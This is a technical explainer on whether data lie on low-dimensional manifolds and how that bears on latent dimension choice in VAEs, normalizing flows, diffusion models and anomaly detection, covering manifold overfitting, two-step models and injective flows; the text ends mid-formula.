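# Do data lie on a low-dimensional manifold? Choosing the latent dimension in VAEs, normalizing flows and anomaly detectors

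## Data dimension, latent dimension and the models in question

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the probability distribution behind a collection of examples, such as photographs or sensor readings, and produces new examples of the same kind. Most such models transform a list of random numbers, the latent variables, into a data point. The designer has to choose the number of latent variables. Some models have far fewer latent variables than the data have coordinates, and others have exactly as many. The usual argument for using fewer is the manifold hypothesis, the claim that high-dimensional data lie on or near a smooth surface of much lower dimension. The choice also affects anomaly detection, where engineers use the same models to flag inputs that do not resemble the training data.

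### Three dimensions of one dataset

*Learning a Kernel Matrix for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Weinberger, Sha and Saul, 2004) uses 400 colour photographs of a teapot, taken from different angles through a full turn. Each photograph has 76 by 101 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 23,028 numbers in total. This is the ambient dimension, D, the number of coordinates in the raw data. The intrinsic dimension, d*, is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Here it is 1, because the angle of the teapot determines all 23,028 numbers.

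The latent dimension, d, is the number of latent coordinates the designer gives a model, and it can differ from both of the other dimensions. Weinberger and colleagues looked for a layout of the photographs that preserved the distances between close neighbours and put all other photographs as far apart as possible. The result was a circle, which needs two coordinates, so d = 2. One coordinate was not enough because the views at 0 and 359 degrees are almost the same but would fall at opposite ends of a line. When they used only the photographs from half a turn, one coordinate was enough.

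The teapot is an example of a general fact. The survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) points out that a d*-dimensional sphere cannot fit into d* coordinates without tearing or overlap, but 2d* + 1 coordinates are enough for any d*-dimensional manifold. So even a designer who knew d* exactly would still have to choose d. For real photographs, researchers don't know d* exactly and have to estimate it.

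### Manifold, support and density

A manifold is a shape that looks like ordinary flat space from close up. *Algorithms for manifold learning* (Cayton, 2005) defines a d*-dimensional manifold as a set in which every point has a neighbourhood that a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches to the space of lists of d* real numbers. For a smooth manifold, the maps and their inverses must also be differentiable. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a ball is two-dimensional. A figure eight is not a manifold, because no neighbourhood of the crossing point looks like a piece of a line.

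The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability. The support of a Gaussian distribution in the plane is the whole plane, since every region has positive probability. If the camera were perfect and the angle could take any value, the support of the teapot photographs would be a closed loop in a space of 23,028 dimensions.

A density is a function whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region. Distributions on thin supports do not have one, at least in the ordinary sense, and a circle in the plane is enough to show why. Suppose that points fall uniformly around a circle of radius 1, and draw a band that extends a distance ε to either side of it. The area of the band is

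π(1 + ε)² − π(1 − ε)² = 4πε.

The band holds all the probability, so the average density inside it must be 1/(4πε). That is about 8 when ε is 0.01 and about 800 when ε is 0.0001, and it grows without limit as the band narrows. The circle itself has zero area, so the integral of any function over it is zero. But the circle has probability 1, so no function on the plane can be the density.

The distribution does have a density along the curve, 1/(2π) per unit of length, which gives the right probabilities when integrated over arc length instead of area. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe the general case, in which one integrates over a manifold using its own length, area or volume. The distinction matters in practice because many generative models define an ordinary density on the full ambient space and are trained to make it large at the data points. If the data occupy a thin set, such a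 model can push its density there towards infinity without learning the correct distribution along the set, a failure known as manifold overfitting.

### Two forms of the manifold hypothesis

In its exact form, the hypothesis is that the data lie on the surface itself. Cayton wrote in 2005 that many datasets have a dimension that is "only artificially high", and that their points are samples from a low-dimensional manifold inside a high-dimensional space. His example was video of a person turning their head, where each frame has many pixels but only a couple of things change. He noted that researchers were still exploring how much real-world data had such structure. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues define the hypothesis mathematically. They assume that the support of the data distribution is a manifold of dimension d* with 0 < d* < D, and that both the manifold and d* are unknown. They think the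 assumption is useful even for a reader who believes it is slightly wrong.

In its approximate form, the hypothesis is only that the data lie near the manifold. In their review *Representation Learning* (2012; journal version 2013), Bengio, Courville and Vincent expected real data to "concentrate in the vicinity of a manifold" of much lower dimension. A footnote adds that points need not lie strictly on the manifold, so long as the density falls off sharply away from it, and that there may be several disconnected manifolds with different dimensions. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan also wrote "near" in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013), where they asked how many samples a statistical test of the hypothesis would need. More recently, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) calls the approximate form a foundational assumption of modern machine learning.

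Lying near a manifold is quite different from lying on one. If we add a little Gaussian noise to the points on the circle, the distribution has an ordinary density again, with the whole plane as its support. It is now strictly two-dimensional, and calling it one-dimensional is an approximation whose quality depends on the amount of noise. Independent sensor noise in every pixel would do the same to the teapot photographs. The exact form of the assumption is therefore easy to reason with but probably false for most camera images. The approximate form is much more plausible, but it is hard to test until someone specifies how close to the manifold the data must be. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024), which also traces the assumption to Cayton, says that people have rarely stated it rigorously.

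The same paper distinguishes the claim that one dataset has low-dimensional structure from the claim that such structure is common among real datasets. Hardly anyone would dispute the first claim for the teapot, but the second is an empirical generalisation that could have been false. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) notes that the hypothesis cannot hold when the coordinates are independent, as the pixels of television static roughly are.

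### Four models and their latent dimensions

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder f turns an input x of D numbers into a code of d numbers, and the decoder g turns the code back into D numbers. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction error small on average:

‖x − g(f(x))‖²,

the squared distance between the input and its copy. When d is smaller than D, the code is a bottleneck, a layer narrower than the data through which all information must pass. If both networks are linear, the method comes down to principal component analysis, which finds the flat subspace closest to the data.

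If the code is at least as wide as the input, the networks don't have to compress x and can copy it perfectly without learning anything about it. Bengio and colleagues describe other ways to constrain a model with a wide latent space. A sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty that pushes most of its latent coordinates toward zero, and a denoising autoencoder has to recover the clean input from a corrupted one.

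This training does not determine which codes are likely, so an autoencoder on its own is not a generative model. With d = 2, the codes of the teapot photographs might form a ring. The decoder would not have been trained on codes from the middle of the ring, so its output for them could be anything.

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, deals with this by fixing the distribution of the codes in advance. To generate a data point, one draws a code z from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, computes g(z), and adds independent Gaussian noise to each of the D output coordinates. The variance of that noise is the decoder variance, γ. The density of a data point x is then an average over all the codes that could have produced it,

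p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz,

where p(z) is the standard Gaussian and p(x|z) is a Gaussian centred on g(z). With a neural network for g this integral is intractable. The VAE therefore trains an encoder that, for each x, outputs a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over plausible codes, and it maximises a lower bound on the log-density, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x).

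E_q is the average over codes drawn from q(z|x). For the Gaussian decoder, the quantity inside it is

log p(x|z) = −‖x − g(z)‖² / (2γ) − (D/2) log(2πγ),

which is a reconstruction error weighted by 1/(2γ), plus a term that rises as γ falls. A small decoder variance makes every error in the copy expensive. The second part of the ELBO, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the standard Gaussian. If the encoder gives a latent coordinate mean m and variance s², that coordinate costs ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²). The cost is zero when m = 0 and s² = 1 for every input, in which case the coordinate carries no information about x. Each latent coordinate has to earn its cost through better reconstruction.

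A VAE usually has a small d, but its decoder noise can put a sample anywhere in the ambient space. The model therefore has an ordinary density that is positive everywhere, so Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues class it as full-dimensional. Its samples fill a thin layer around the surface formed by the decoder's noiseless outputs.

A normalizing flow has no such noise. It uses a single differentiable map g from latent space to data space, with a differentiable inverse f, and computes the density of a data point exactly by the change-of-variables formula:

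p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det J_f(x)|.

Here p_Z is the density of the latent variables, usually a standard Gaussian, and J_f(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a small volume around x. In one dimension, if g doubles every number, it spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density halves.

The formula needs d = D because J_f has d rows and D columns, and only a square matrix has a determinant. More fundamentally, a differentiable map between spaces of different dimension cannot have a differentiable inverse. If g(f(x)) = x for every x in the ambient space, then J_g J_f must be the D-by-D identity matrix, which has rank D. The product has rank at most d because J_f has only d rows, so d cannot be less than D. The same argument applied to f(g(z)) = z shows that d cannot be greater than D. A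 flow for the teapot photographs therefore has 23,028 latent coordinates to represent one angle.

When d < D, the square root of det(J_gᵀ J_g) can replace the ordinary determinant in the formula. The formula then gives a density only on the surface that g traces out, so data points off that surface have no density.

Determinants of large matrices are slow to compute, so designers build flows from layers whose determinants are quick to compute. In one common design, used by RealNVP and Glow, each layer splits the coordinates into two groups. It leaves the first group unchanged and scales and shifts the second by amounts that a neural network computes from the first. The layer is easy to invert because the network can recompute those amounts from the unchanged group. The layer's matrix of derivatives is triangular, so its determinant is the product of the scaling factors. The next layer splits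 the coordinates differently.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a gradual corruption of the data. In a common version, the noisy form of a data point x₀ at time t is

x_t = √(1 − σ_t²) · x₀ + σ_t · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise with D coordinates and σ_t rises from 0 to nearly 1. By the end almost nothing of x₀ remains. A network learns to estimate the score of the noisy data, which is the gradient of their log-density and points towards more probable inputs. During training the original x₀ is known, and the target is −ε/σ_t, so the network is in effect guessing the noise. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and follows the process backwards in small steps.

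The starting noise has D dimensions when the model works directly on pixels. The backward process also has a deterministic version, in which each starting point leads to one image and the path can run either way. This makes the diffusion model a kind of continuous normalizing flow whose latent vector is the starting noise, so d = D. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, describes a related method called flow matching, in which the network learns the velocity that carries noise to data, along straight lines in the simplest case. The starting noise again has as many dimensions as the data.

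In a latent diffusion model, by contrast, an autoencoder first compresses the images and the diffusion process then runs on the codes, so the noise has only as many dimensions as a code.

A model's latent dimension does not determine the dimension of the distributions it can learn. In a diffusion model, the noised data have a density on the full D-dimensional space at every noise level above zero, even if the original data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. The reverse process can still end on such a manifold. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues therefore count pixel-space diffusion models among those that can learn low-dimensional manifolds, despite their D-dimensional noise.

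### Two anomaly scores and a way to compare them

Anomaly detection is the task of deciding whether a new input belongs with a model's training data. The anomalies in a test are often out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different source than the training data. For a model trained on photographs of the teapot, these could be photographs of a kettle. The detector assigns each input a score, and a high score marks a suspected anomaly.

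One anomaly score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. A network with a narrow code should learn to copy only the kind of input it was trained on, and so copy anomalies badly. Duarte and colleagues warn that a flexible autoencoder with a large latent space can learn to copy any input, so the user has to tune the latent dimension d. The other score is the negative log-density, −log p(x), from a model such as a normalizing flow. It treats improbable inputs as anomalous, though Duarte and colleagues report that in high dimensions a flow can give out-of-distribution (OOD) data a higher density than its own training data.

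A detector flags an input as an anomaly when its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, over all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting half. Suppose two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.6, and three normal inputs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, while a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score anomalies lower than normal inputs.

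### Three positions

Researchers who favour a small latent space hold that data lie on or near a manifold of dimension far below D, and that a model should find this manifold and learn the distribution on it. Others favour keeping all D dimensions, because a bottleneck discards information and an invertible map gives an exact density for every input. A third group accepts that data have few independent directions of variation but rejects the idea that they form a single manifold, since the number of directions may change from place to place and the shape may have crossings or corners where no smooth surface fits.

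## The case for a latent space smaller than the data

Researchers who favour a small latent space argue that real data have few independent directions of variation and that a model that defines a density over the whole ambient space can fail to learn such data. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues set out both arguments in their 2024 survey.

### Why data should have few dimensions

The survey's first argument is a thought experiment in which every pixel of an image is set to a random value, over and over, until a person accepts the result as a natural photograph. For practical purposes this never happens, so natural images are extremely sparse in the space of all images. They also vary smoothly, since one can always deform a natural image slightly and keep it natural. A low-dimensional manifold has both properties, since it has zero volume and one can move smoothly along it from any point.

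The thought experiment is weak evidence on its own, because a region that filled one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of image space would be just as hard to hit by chance and could still have the full dimension D. Small deformations show that an image can vary in some directions, but not that there are few of them. As evidence that there are few, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that people can compress images heavily without a visible change, and that some generators produce convincing images from short codes.

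The argument from sample complexity is more quantitative. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability on each data point and averages the bumps. For a density with two continuous derivatives, the estimate's mean squared error falls in proportion to n^(−4/(D+4)), where n is the number of data points and D is the dimension of the data. Cutting the error by a factor of ten therefore takes 10^((D+4)/4) times as much data. That is about 32 times as much when D = 2 and a million times when D = 20. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with D = 3,072, it is 10⁷⁶⁹ times.

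If the data lie on a manifold, an adapted version of the method has the same error rate with d* in place of D. The amount of data needed still grows exponentially, but with the intrinsic dimension d* rather than D. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite similar results for classification and for data that lie only near a manifold. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan wanted the sample size for fitting a manifold to depend on the manifold's dimension, volume and reach, but not on D. The reach is small when the manifold bends sharply or nearly touches itself.

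Neural networks learn image distributions from datasets of ordinary size. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues take this as evidence for the manifold hypothesis, because it would be impossible without some special structure in the data.

This is good evidence for structure, but structures other than a manifold would also make density estimation easy. If all the coordinates were independent, as in television static, one could estimate D separate one-dimensional densities and multiply them, even though the data would have no low-dimensional support.

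At least in the simple case of data on a flat subspace, a model can benefit from a low intrinsic dimension without having a small latent space. *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023) gives an error bound for diffusion models trained on such data. The bound depends on the dimension of the subspace and not on D, although the starting noise has all D dimensions. The case for a small latent space therefore depends mostly on the problems with full-dimensional densities.

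### Manifold overfitting

*Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) starts with data that take only two values, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model is a mixture of two Gaussians with adjustable centres and weights and a shared width. If the centres are at −1 and 1 and the width shrinks towards zero, the density at both values grows without limit. This happens whether the weights are the correct 0.3 and 0.7 or, for example, 0.8 and 0.2. A very high likelihood therefore shows that the model has located the two values, but not that its weights are correct.

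The same problem arises when the data vary continuously. Suppose that all the data lie on the x-axis of the plane, so D = 2 and d* = 1, and that x follows some distribution p*(x). Let the model's density be q(x) times a Gaussian of width s in the y direction. Every data point has y = 0, so its log-density under the model is

log p(x, 0) = log q(x) − log s − ½ log(2π).

Training maximises the average of this quantity over the data. The log q(x) term measures how well the model has learned the distribution along the axis, while −log s depends only on how tightly the model concentrates around the axis. Reducing s from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average by log 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit of log-density with natural logarithms), whatever q is.

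Let p* be a standard Gaussian. A model with the correct q and s = 0.1 has an average log-density of −0.04. Shifting q by one standard deviation lowers the average by exactly 0.5 nats. But if we also reduce s to 0.01, the average rises to 1.77, so the model with the wrong q scores 1.80 nats higher than the model with the correct one.

The imbalance grows with the number of directions off the manifold, D − d*. Shrinking the width tenfold in each of them gains 2.30 × (D − d*) nats. If CIFAR-10 had an intrinsic dimension of 20, the gain would be about 7,000 nats per image, and an error of 0.5 nats in the distribution along the manifold would hardly be noticeable.

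The 2022 paper proves a general version. For any smooth distribution on the manifold, even a wrong one, there is a sequence of full-dimensional densities that converges to it, while the density grows to infinity at every point of the manifold and falls to zero away from it. The proof adds Gaussian noise to the chosen distribution and lets the noise shrink. Alternating between two such sequences can make the likelihood grow without limit while the model never converges to any distribution. Dai and Wipf had already proved a version for VAEs in 2019. The 2022 theorem required the manifold to be analytic, a strong form of smoothness, but the 2024 survey shows that ordinary smoothness is enough.

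Manifold overfitting differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training points and gives new points a low density. Ordinary overfitting can be detected on a held-out test set, and more data makes memorising harder. In manifold overfitting, the test points lie on the same manifold as the training points and get the same enormous density. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues conclude that comparing training and test likelihoods cannot reveal the problem, and that even infinite data would not remove it.

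The theorem shows that bad models can reach unlimited likelihood, but not that training produces them. In the plane example, the best q for any fixed s is still p*, because no other density has a higher average of log q(x). An optimiser that could perfect q while shrinking s would therefore get both right. But since there is no best s, training has to stop short of an optimum, and how good q is by then depends on the path training took.

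### Does training find the right distribution?

The most careful study of this question, *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data* (Koehler, Mehta and colleagues, 2021), tested VAEs on synthetic data. The first experiments used linear encoders and decoders, with Gaussian data from a flat subspace of 3 to 12 dimensions in an ambient space of 12 or 20. The VAEs found the correct subspace every time, but learned the wrong distribution on it.

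Koehler and colleagues measured the mismatch using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal directions of the data. The size of the error in these eigenvalues, divided by the size of the true ones, ranged from 0.30 to 0.71 across the seven settings. In one six-dimensional example, the largest variance was 16.4 in the data and 7.85 in the VAE's samples.

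Their analysis of the loss helps to explain this. As the decoder variance goes to zero, the loss can fall without limit as long as the VAE copies the data perfectly and leaves enough latent coordinates unused. Doubling the decoder's output and halving the encoder's leaves the copies unchanged, so perfect copying does not determine the spread of the samples. An earlier result showed that when the data fill the whole ambient space, every global optimum of a linear VAE matches the true distribution exactly, which suggests that the mismatch arises because the data have fewer dimensions than the space around them.

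Nonlinear VAEs did worse, because they often failed even to find the right manifold. One VAE with 8 latent coordinates was trained on points on an ordinary sphere, padded with zeros to 16 coordinates. More than half of its samples fell inside the sphere instead of on it, even though its decoder variance and reconstruction error were close to zero. In another run, a VAE trained on data from a curved 7-dimensional surface produced samples that resembled a Gaussian cloud.

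The 2022 paper gives two more examples. A VAE trained on the values −1 and 1 gave the value 1 a probability of 0.53 instead of the correct 0.7. The second example is an energy-based model, in which a network assigns each point an energy and the density is proportional to e^(−energy). It was trained on points from a circle, most of them on the right-hand side. The model's density was concentrated around the circle but was highest at the top.

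So training can go wrong in the way the theorem allows. But the evidence covers only a few kinds of model and mostly small artificial datasets, and the survey goes beyond it by citing the VAE study against likelihood training in general. A large flow trained on photographs may not behave like a linear VAE with 20 latent coordinates.

### The likelihood instability theorem

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proved in 2024 that adding a penalty to steer training towards the correct distribution, a natural response to manifold overfitting, would not remove the exploding densities. Whenever a sequence of full-dimensional densities converges to a distribution whose support has zero volume, the densities must grow without limit near every point of the support and come arbitrarily close to zero almost everywhere else.

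The 2022 theorem shows that some bad models have exploding densities, and the 2024 theorem shows that every model that approaches the true distribution does too, however it is trained. A penalty that kept the densities stable would therefore also keep the model from reaching the true distribution. The 2024 theorem also covers supports that are not manifolds, such as shapes with crossings and corners.

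The plane example illustrates this instability. At height y above the axis, the log-density is y²/(2s²) lower than on the axis. When s is 0.0001, moving a point only 0.001 off the axis lowers the log-density by 50 nats. A flow must also squash D-dimensional noise almost flat, so its inverse must stretch tiny differences enormously. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite experiments in which trained flows were not numerically invertible, although they are invertible by design.

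The theorem describes a limit in which the model converges to a distribution with no thickness. Defenders of full-dimensional models reply that real data contain noise, which keeps s above a minimum value. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) treats added noise as theoretically necessary for likelihood training on thin supports. But too much noise hides the geometry of the data, and too little brings the singularity back and can make the estimate inconsistent, meaning it may not approach the truth even with unlimited data.

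### KL divergence and Wasserstein distance

The usual justification for maximum likelihood is that it minimises the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model:

KL(p* ‖ p) = E[log p*(x)] − E[log p(x)],

where both averages are over the data. The model affects only the last term, so raising the average log-likelihood lowers the divergence, which reaches zero when p = p*.

This formula applies only when both densities are defined relative to the same measure, such as area. If some region has probability zero under the model but positive probability under the data, the KL divergence is infinite by definition. Here the x-axis contains all the data, but it has no area, so every ordinary density on the plane gives it probability zero. The divergence is therefore infinite for every s above zero and every q, including the correct one. Likelihood keeps rising as s shrinks, but it no longer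 measures progress towards p*.

The KL divergence can also be infinite between two thin distributions. If the model's support is a curve just beside the data's curve, the divergence is infinite however small the gap.

Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart points are. Imagine the two distributions as piles of earth. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance over which one must carry the earth to turn one pile into the other:

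W₁(p*, p) = min E‖X − Y‖,

where X follows p*, Y follows p, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. Nothing in this definition requires a density.

In the plane example, turning the data into samples from the model with the correct q only requires moving points up or down. They move about 0.8s on average, which is 0.08 when s = 0.1 and goes to zero as s does. The model with the shifted q stays about 1 away from the data, however small s is. Wasserstein distance therefore ranks the two models correctly, whereas likelihood reversed their order.

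Wasserstein distance, however, is hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions. Wasserstein generative adversarial networks train a second network to approximate it, but training two networks against each other is often unstable. Two-step models optimize a related objective without adversarial training.

### Two-step models

A two-step model first trains an autoencoder to minimise reconstruction error. It then freezes the encoder f and the decoder, and fits a density p_Z to the codes, usually by maximising the average log p_Z(f(x)). To generate a data point, one draws a code from p_Z and decodes it.

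In the plane example, the encoder can map (x, y) to x and the decoder can map z to (z, 0). The density model then has only the x values to fit. There is no width s to shrink, so nothing offsets the 0.5 nats lost to an error in q.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proved in 2022 that this works in general, provided that d = d*, the autoencoder reconstructs every data point perfectly, and both networks and the data distribution are smooth. The codes then have an ordinary density in d dimensions, which maximum likelihood can learn, and decoded samples from that density follow the true data distribution.

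The 2024 survey adds an argument from Wasserstein distance. Suppose that the density model has learned the distribution of the codes exactly. Then the copies g(f(x)) of the data have the same distribution as the model's samples. Moving each data point x to its own copy is therefore one way of turning the data into the model's distribution. It may not be the cheapest way, so

W₁(p*, p) ≤ E‖x − g(f(x))‖.

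With the squared error that autoencoders normally use, the same reasoning bounds the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance. The inequality is valid because of the density model, and training the autoencoder makes its right-hand side small. Fitting the density cannot increase the reconstruction error, which does not depend on p_Z. An earlier paper claimed that the two sides were equal, but Lee and colleagues found an error in its proof in 2024, so only the upper bound stands for ordinary encoders.

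These results assume unlimited data, very flexible networks and perfect optimisation. The condition d = d* can also conflict with perfect reconstruction, as with the teapot photographs, which have d* = 1 but need d = 2. Their codes then form a ring in the plane, and a density model trained by maximum likelihood can overfit to the ring. This is still an improvement, because the number of surplus dimensions falls from 23,027 to 1. If d is below d*, the model cannot recover the distribution.

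The 2022 paper tested two-step models on four image datasets, using d = 20 without tuning it. The scores below are Fréchet inception distances (FID), which compare the features of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. An autoregressive model predicts each coordinate from the ones before it and has a full-dimensional density.

| Model | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs |
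|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 197.4 | 188.9 | 311.5 | 270.3 |
| Larger VAE, noise added to the data | 185.9 | 183.4 | 302.2 | 257.8 |
| VAE and flow, trained jointly | 163.2 | 158.5 | 252.6 | 261.8 |
| VAE, then flow on its codes | 70.3 | 73.0 | 52.9 | 175.1 |
| Larger autoregressive model | 98.7 | 72.7 | 168.3 | 162.6 |
| The same, noise added to the data | 34.7 | 23.1 | 149.2 | 136.1 |
| Autoencoder, then autoregressive model on its codes | 72.0 | 76.0 | 60.1 | 186.9 |

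The VAE results fit the theory well. Training the flow separately on the VAE's codes helped far more than training the same two parts jointly by maximum likelihood, so the flow's extra flexibility cannot explain the gain. Adding noise to the data barely helped. But the autoregressive model trained on noisy data beat its two-step counterpart on three of the four datasets. The paper describes some of its scores as unreliable, so this exception may be weaker than it looks. The size of the benefit depends on the full-dimensional model used for comparison.

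Latent diffusion models are two-step models too, with a diffusion model as the density on the codes.

### Injective flows

An autoencoder trained only to copy its inputs may produce codes whose distribution is hard to model. Training the autoencoder and the density model p_Z together by adding their losses fails, because the total can improve without the model learning anything about the data. The encoder can shrink all the codes tenfold while the decoder enlarges them again. The copies stay the same, but the codes are packed more densely, so the average of log p_Z(f(x)) can rise by 2.30 × d nats. Repeating this raises the average without limit.

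Injective flows correct for the shrinking. Their decoder g maps d latent coordinates into D data coordinates and never sends two codes to the same point. The log-density on the resulting surface is

log p_Z(f(x)) − ½ log det(J_gᵀ J_g).

The determinant term measures how much g stretches a small volume of codes. If the codes shrink tenfold, g has to stretch them ten times as much in each of d directions, and the term subtracts exactly the 2.30 × d nats.

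*Tractable Density Estimation on Learned Manifolds with Conformal Embedding Flows* (2021) notes that any point off the model's surface has a log-likelihood of minus infinity. During training, almost every data point is slightly off the surface. One can instead project each point onto the surface and use the density there, but then a model can achieve a high likelihood with the wrong surface. In the plane example, if the model's surface were the y-axis, every data point would project to the origin, where the density could be arbitrarily high.

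Brehmer and Cranmer pointed out this problem in 2020 and avoided it by training in two steps. The decoder of their M-flow pads the d latent coordinates with D − d zeros and passes the result through an ordinary D-dimensional flow. The encoder inverts the flow and drops the extra coordinates. Training first minimises the reconstruction error and then fits a d-dimensional flow to the codes, so it never has to compute the determinant. However, the surface is then learned without using the density. Razavi, Mehmanchi and colleagues argue in *Joint Manifold Learning and Density Estimation Using Normalizing Flows* (2022) that this separation can lead to poor density estimates.

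*Rectangular Flows for Manifold Learning* (2021) trains both parts together by maximising

log p_Z(f(x)) − ½ log det(J_gᵀ J_g) − β‖x − g(f(x))‖²,

where β sets the weight of the reconstruction error and is there to keep the surface close to the data. The difficulty is the determinant. J_g has D × d entries, which for CIFAR-10 with d = 20 means 61,440 numbers per image, and training needs the gradient of an expression built from all of them. The method can estimate that gradient from random vectors, which saves memory but makes the gradient noisier. According to the 2024 survey, it struggles with data of higher dimension than CIFAR-10.

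Conformal embedding flows make the determinant easy to compute by restricting g to maps that preserve angles. Such a map stretches all directions at a point by the same factor λ, so the determinant term is d log λ. But these maps can represent far fewer surfaces.

Razavi and colleagues instead kept a standard flow with D latent coordinates and reserved the first d for the manifold. Their loss is the usual negative log-likelihood plus a penalty on the difference between each image and its reconstruction with the other latent coordinates set to zero. The penalty grows quadratically for small pixel errors and linearly for large ones, so a few badly reconstructed pixels do not dominate it. Their method avoids both separate training and the computationally demanding determinant. However, the loss still contains a full-dimensional likelihood, so the instability theorem applies to it.

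*Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) introduces the free-form injective flow, which replaces the invertible layers with an ordinary encoder and decoder and estimates the gradient of the determinant term with less computation. The paper also identifies a flaw in the joint objective above. If the networks are flexible enough, the model can raise the objective without limit, despite the reconstruction penalty, by learning a surface that bends more and more sharply instead of the surface on which the data lie.

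The paper modifies the objective to avoid the problem. The resulting model outperformed comparable injective flows and, on a standard benchmark, matched or outperformed other autoencoder-based generators. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues find the modification sensible but theoretically ad hoc, and consider it unclear whether the model is guaranteed to learn the manifold. For images, fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the codes after training still improved the results, so a separate density step remained useful even with joint training.

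*Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (2025) makes some progress on such guarantees by adding losses that control the geometry of the learned surface. If these losses are small enough, the learned distribution is provably supported on a smooth manifold close to the true one and has a smooth density on it. The proof assumes small losses, so whether gradient descent achieves them on real images remains an empirical question.

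## The case for a latent space as large as the data

Defenders of full-dimensional models respond to concerns about manifold overfitting by saying that real data are noisy. They also argue that a bottleneck discards information and requires the designer to guess a dimension, whereas a model with D latent coordinates can find low-dimensional structure without either problem.

### The noise floor

Suppose that, in the earlier plane example, measurement noise moves each data point off the x-axis by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation τ. The average log-density of a model with width s and distribution q along the axis becomes

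E[log q(x)] − log s − τ²/(2s²) − ½ log(2π).

The new third term stops the collapse. If τ = 0.1, shrinking s from 0.1 to 0.01 still gains 2.30 nats from the second term, but it loses 49.5 from the third. The best width is s = τ. At that width, only a better q can raise the likelihood, so the model with the shifted q can no longer have the highest likelihood.

The noise floor gives the likelihood a correct optimum, but the directions off the surface still dominate the loss. If CIFAR-10 had an intrinsic dimension of 20, there would be 3,052 such directions. A model whose width was wrong by 1% in each of them would lose about 0.3 nats, more than half the loss from the shifted q. The model therefore has to fit the noise very precisely before errors along the surface affect training much.

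Digital images need added noise for another reason. An 8-bit pixel value is one of 256 numbers, so the images occupy a grid of isolated points, and a density could grow without limit by putting a narrow spike on each one. The standard remedy is dequantisation, which adds uniform noise as wide as one step of the grid to every pixel value. The model's probability for a discrete image x is then the integral of its density over the grid cell that belongs to x:

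P(x) = ∫ p(x + u) du.

If the unit of measurement is one grid step, each cell has volume 1, and Jensen's inequality gives

E_u[log p(x + u)] ≤ log P(x) ≤ 0.

The average log-density in training therefore cannot exceed zero. Researchers usually report −log₂ P(x) divided by D, in bits per dimension, where lower is better. A model that gives all 256 values equal probability scores 8.

A flow can have a bounded likelihood and still fail to produce usable samples. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, introduced TarFlow, a flow built from transformers. When they trained it with dequantisation noise alone, sampling constantly ran into numerical problems and produced no sensible images. They suspect that the noise was too narrow, so the flow had to map a distribution with almost no width in some directions onto a full Gaussian. With pixel values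 scaled from −1 to 1, dequantisation noise has a standard deviation of about 0.002. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05, more than twenty times as large, gave the best images.

A flow trained this way generates noisy images, which then need cleaning. For a noisy image y with noise level σ, the average of all the clean images that could have produced it is

y + σ² ∇log p(y),

where p is the density of the noisy images. The flow has learned exactly this density, so it can clean its own samples without a second network.

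### No need to choose d

The guarantee for two-step models requires d = d*, but nobody knows d* for photographs, and it may not be a single number. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a full-dimensional density model on greyscale ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. They estimated the number of directions in which each image could vary at different noise levels. Over a wide range of levels, the estimates spanned almost the full range from zero to 4,096 dimensions. They were low for images of small objects on blank backgrounds and nearly 4,096 for images full of dense texture.

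At very low noise these estimates must approach 4,096, because the model's density is positive everywhere by construction. That cannot explain why the estimates differ so much between images at the same noise level. If the differences are real, a bottleneck wide enough for the textured images would be far too wide for the blank ones.

Someone who wants a short code can still choose its length after training a full-dimensional flow. Galperin and Köthe (2025), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, rank the latent coordinates by

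H_i = ½(1 + log 2π) + E[log ‖J_i(z)‖],

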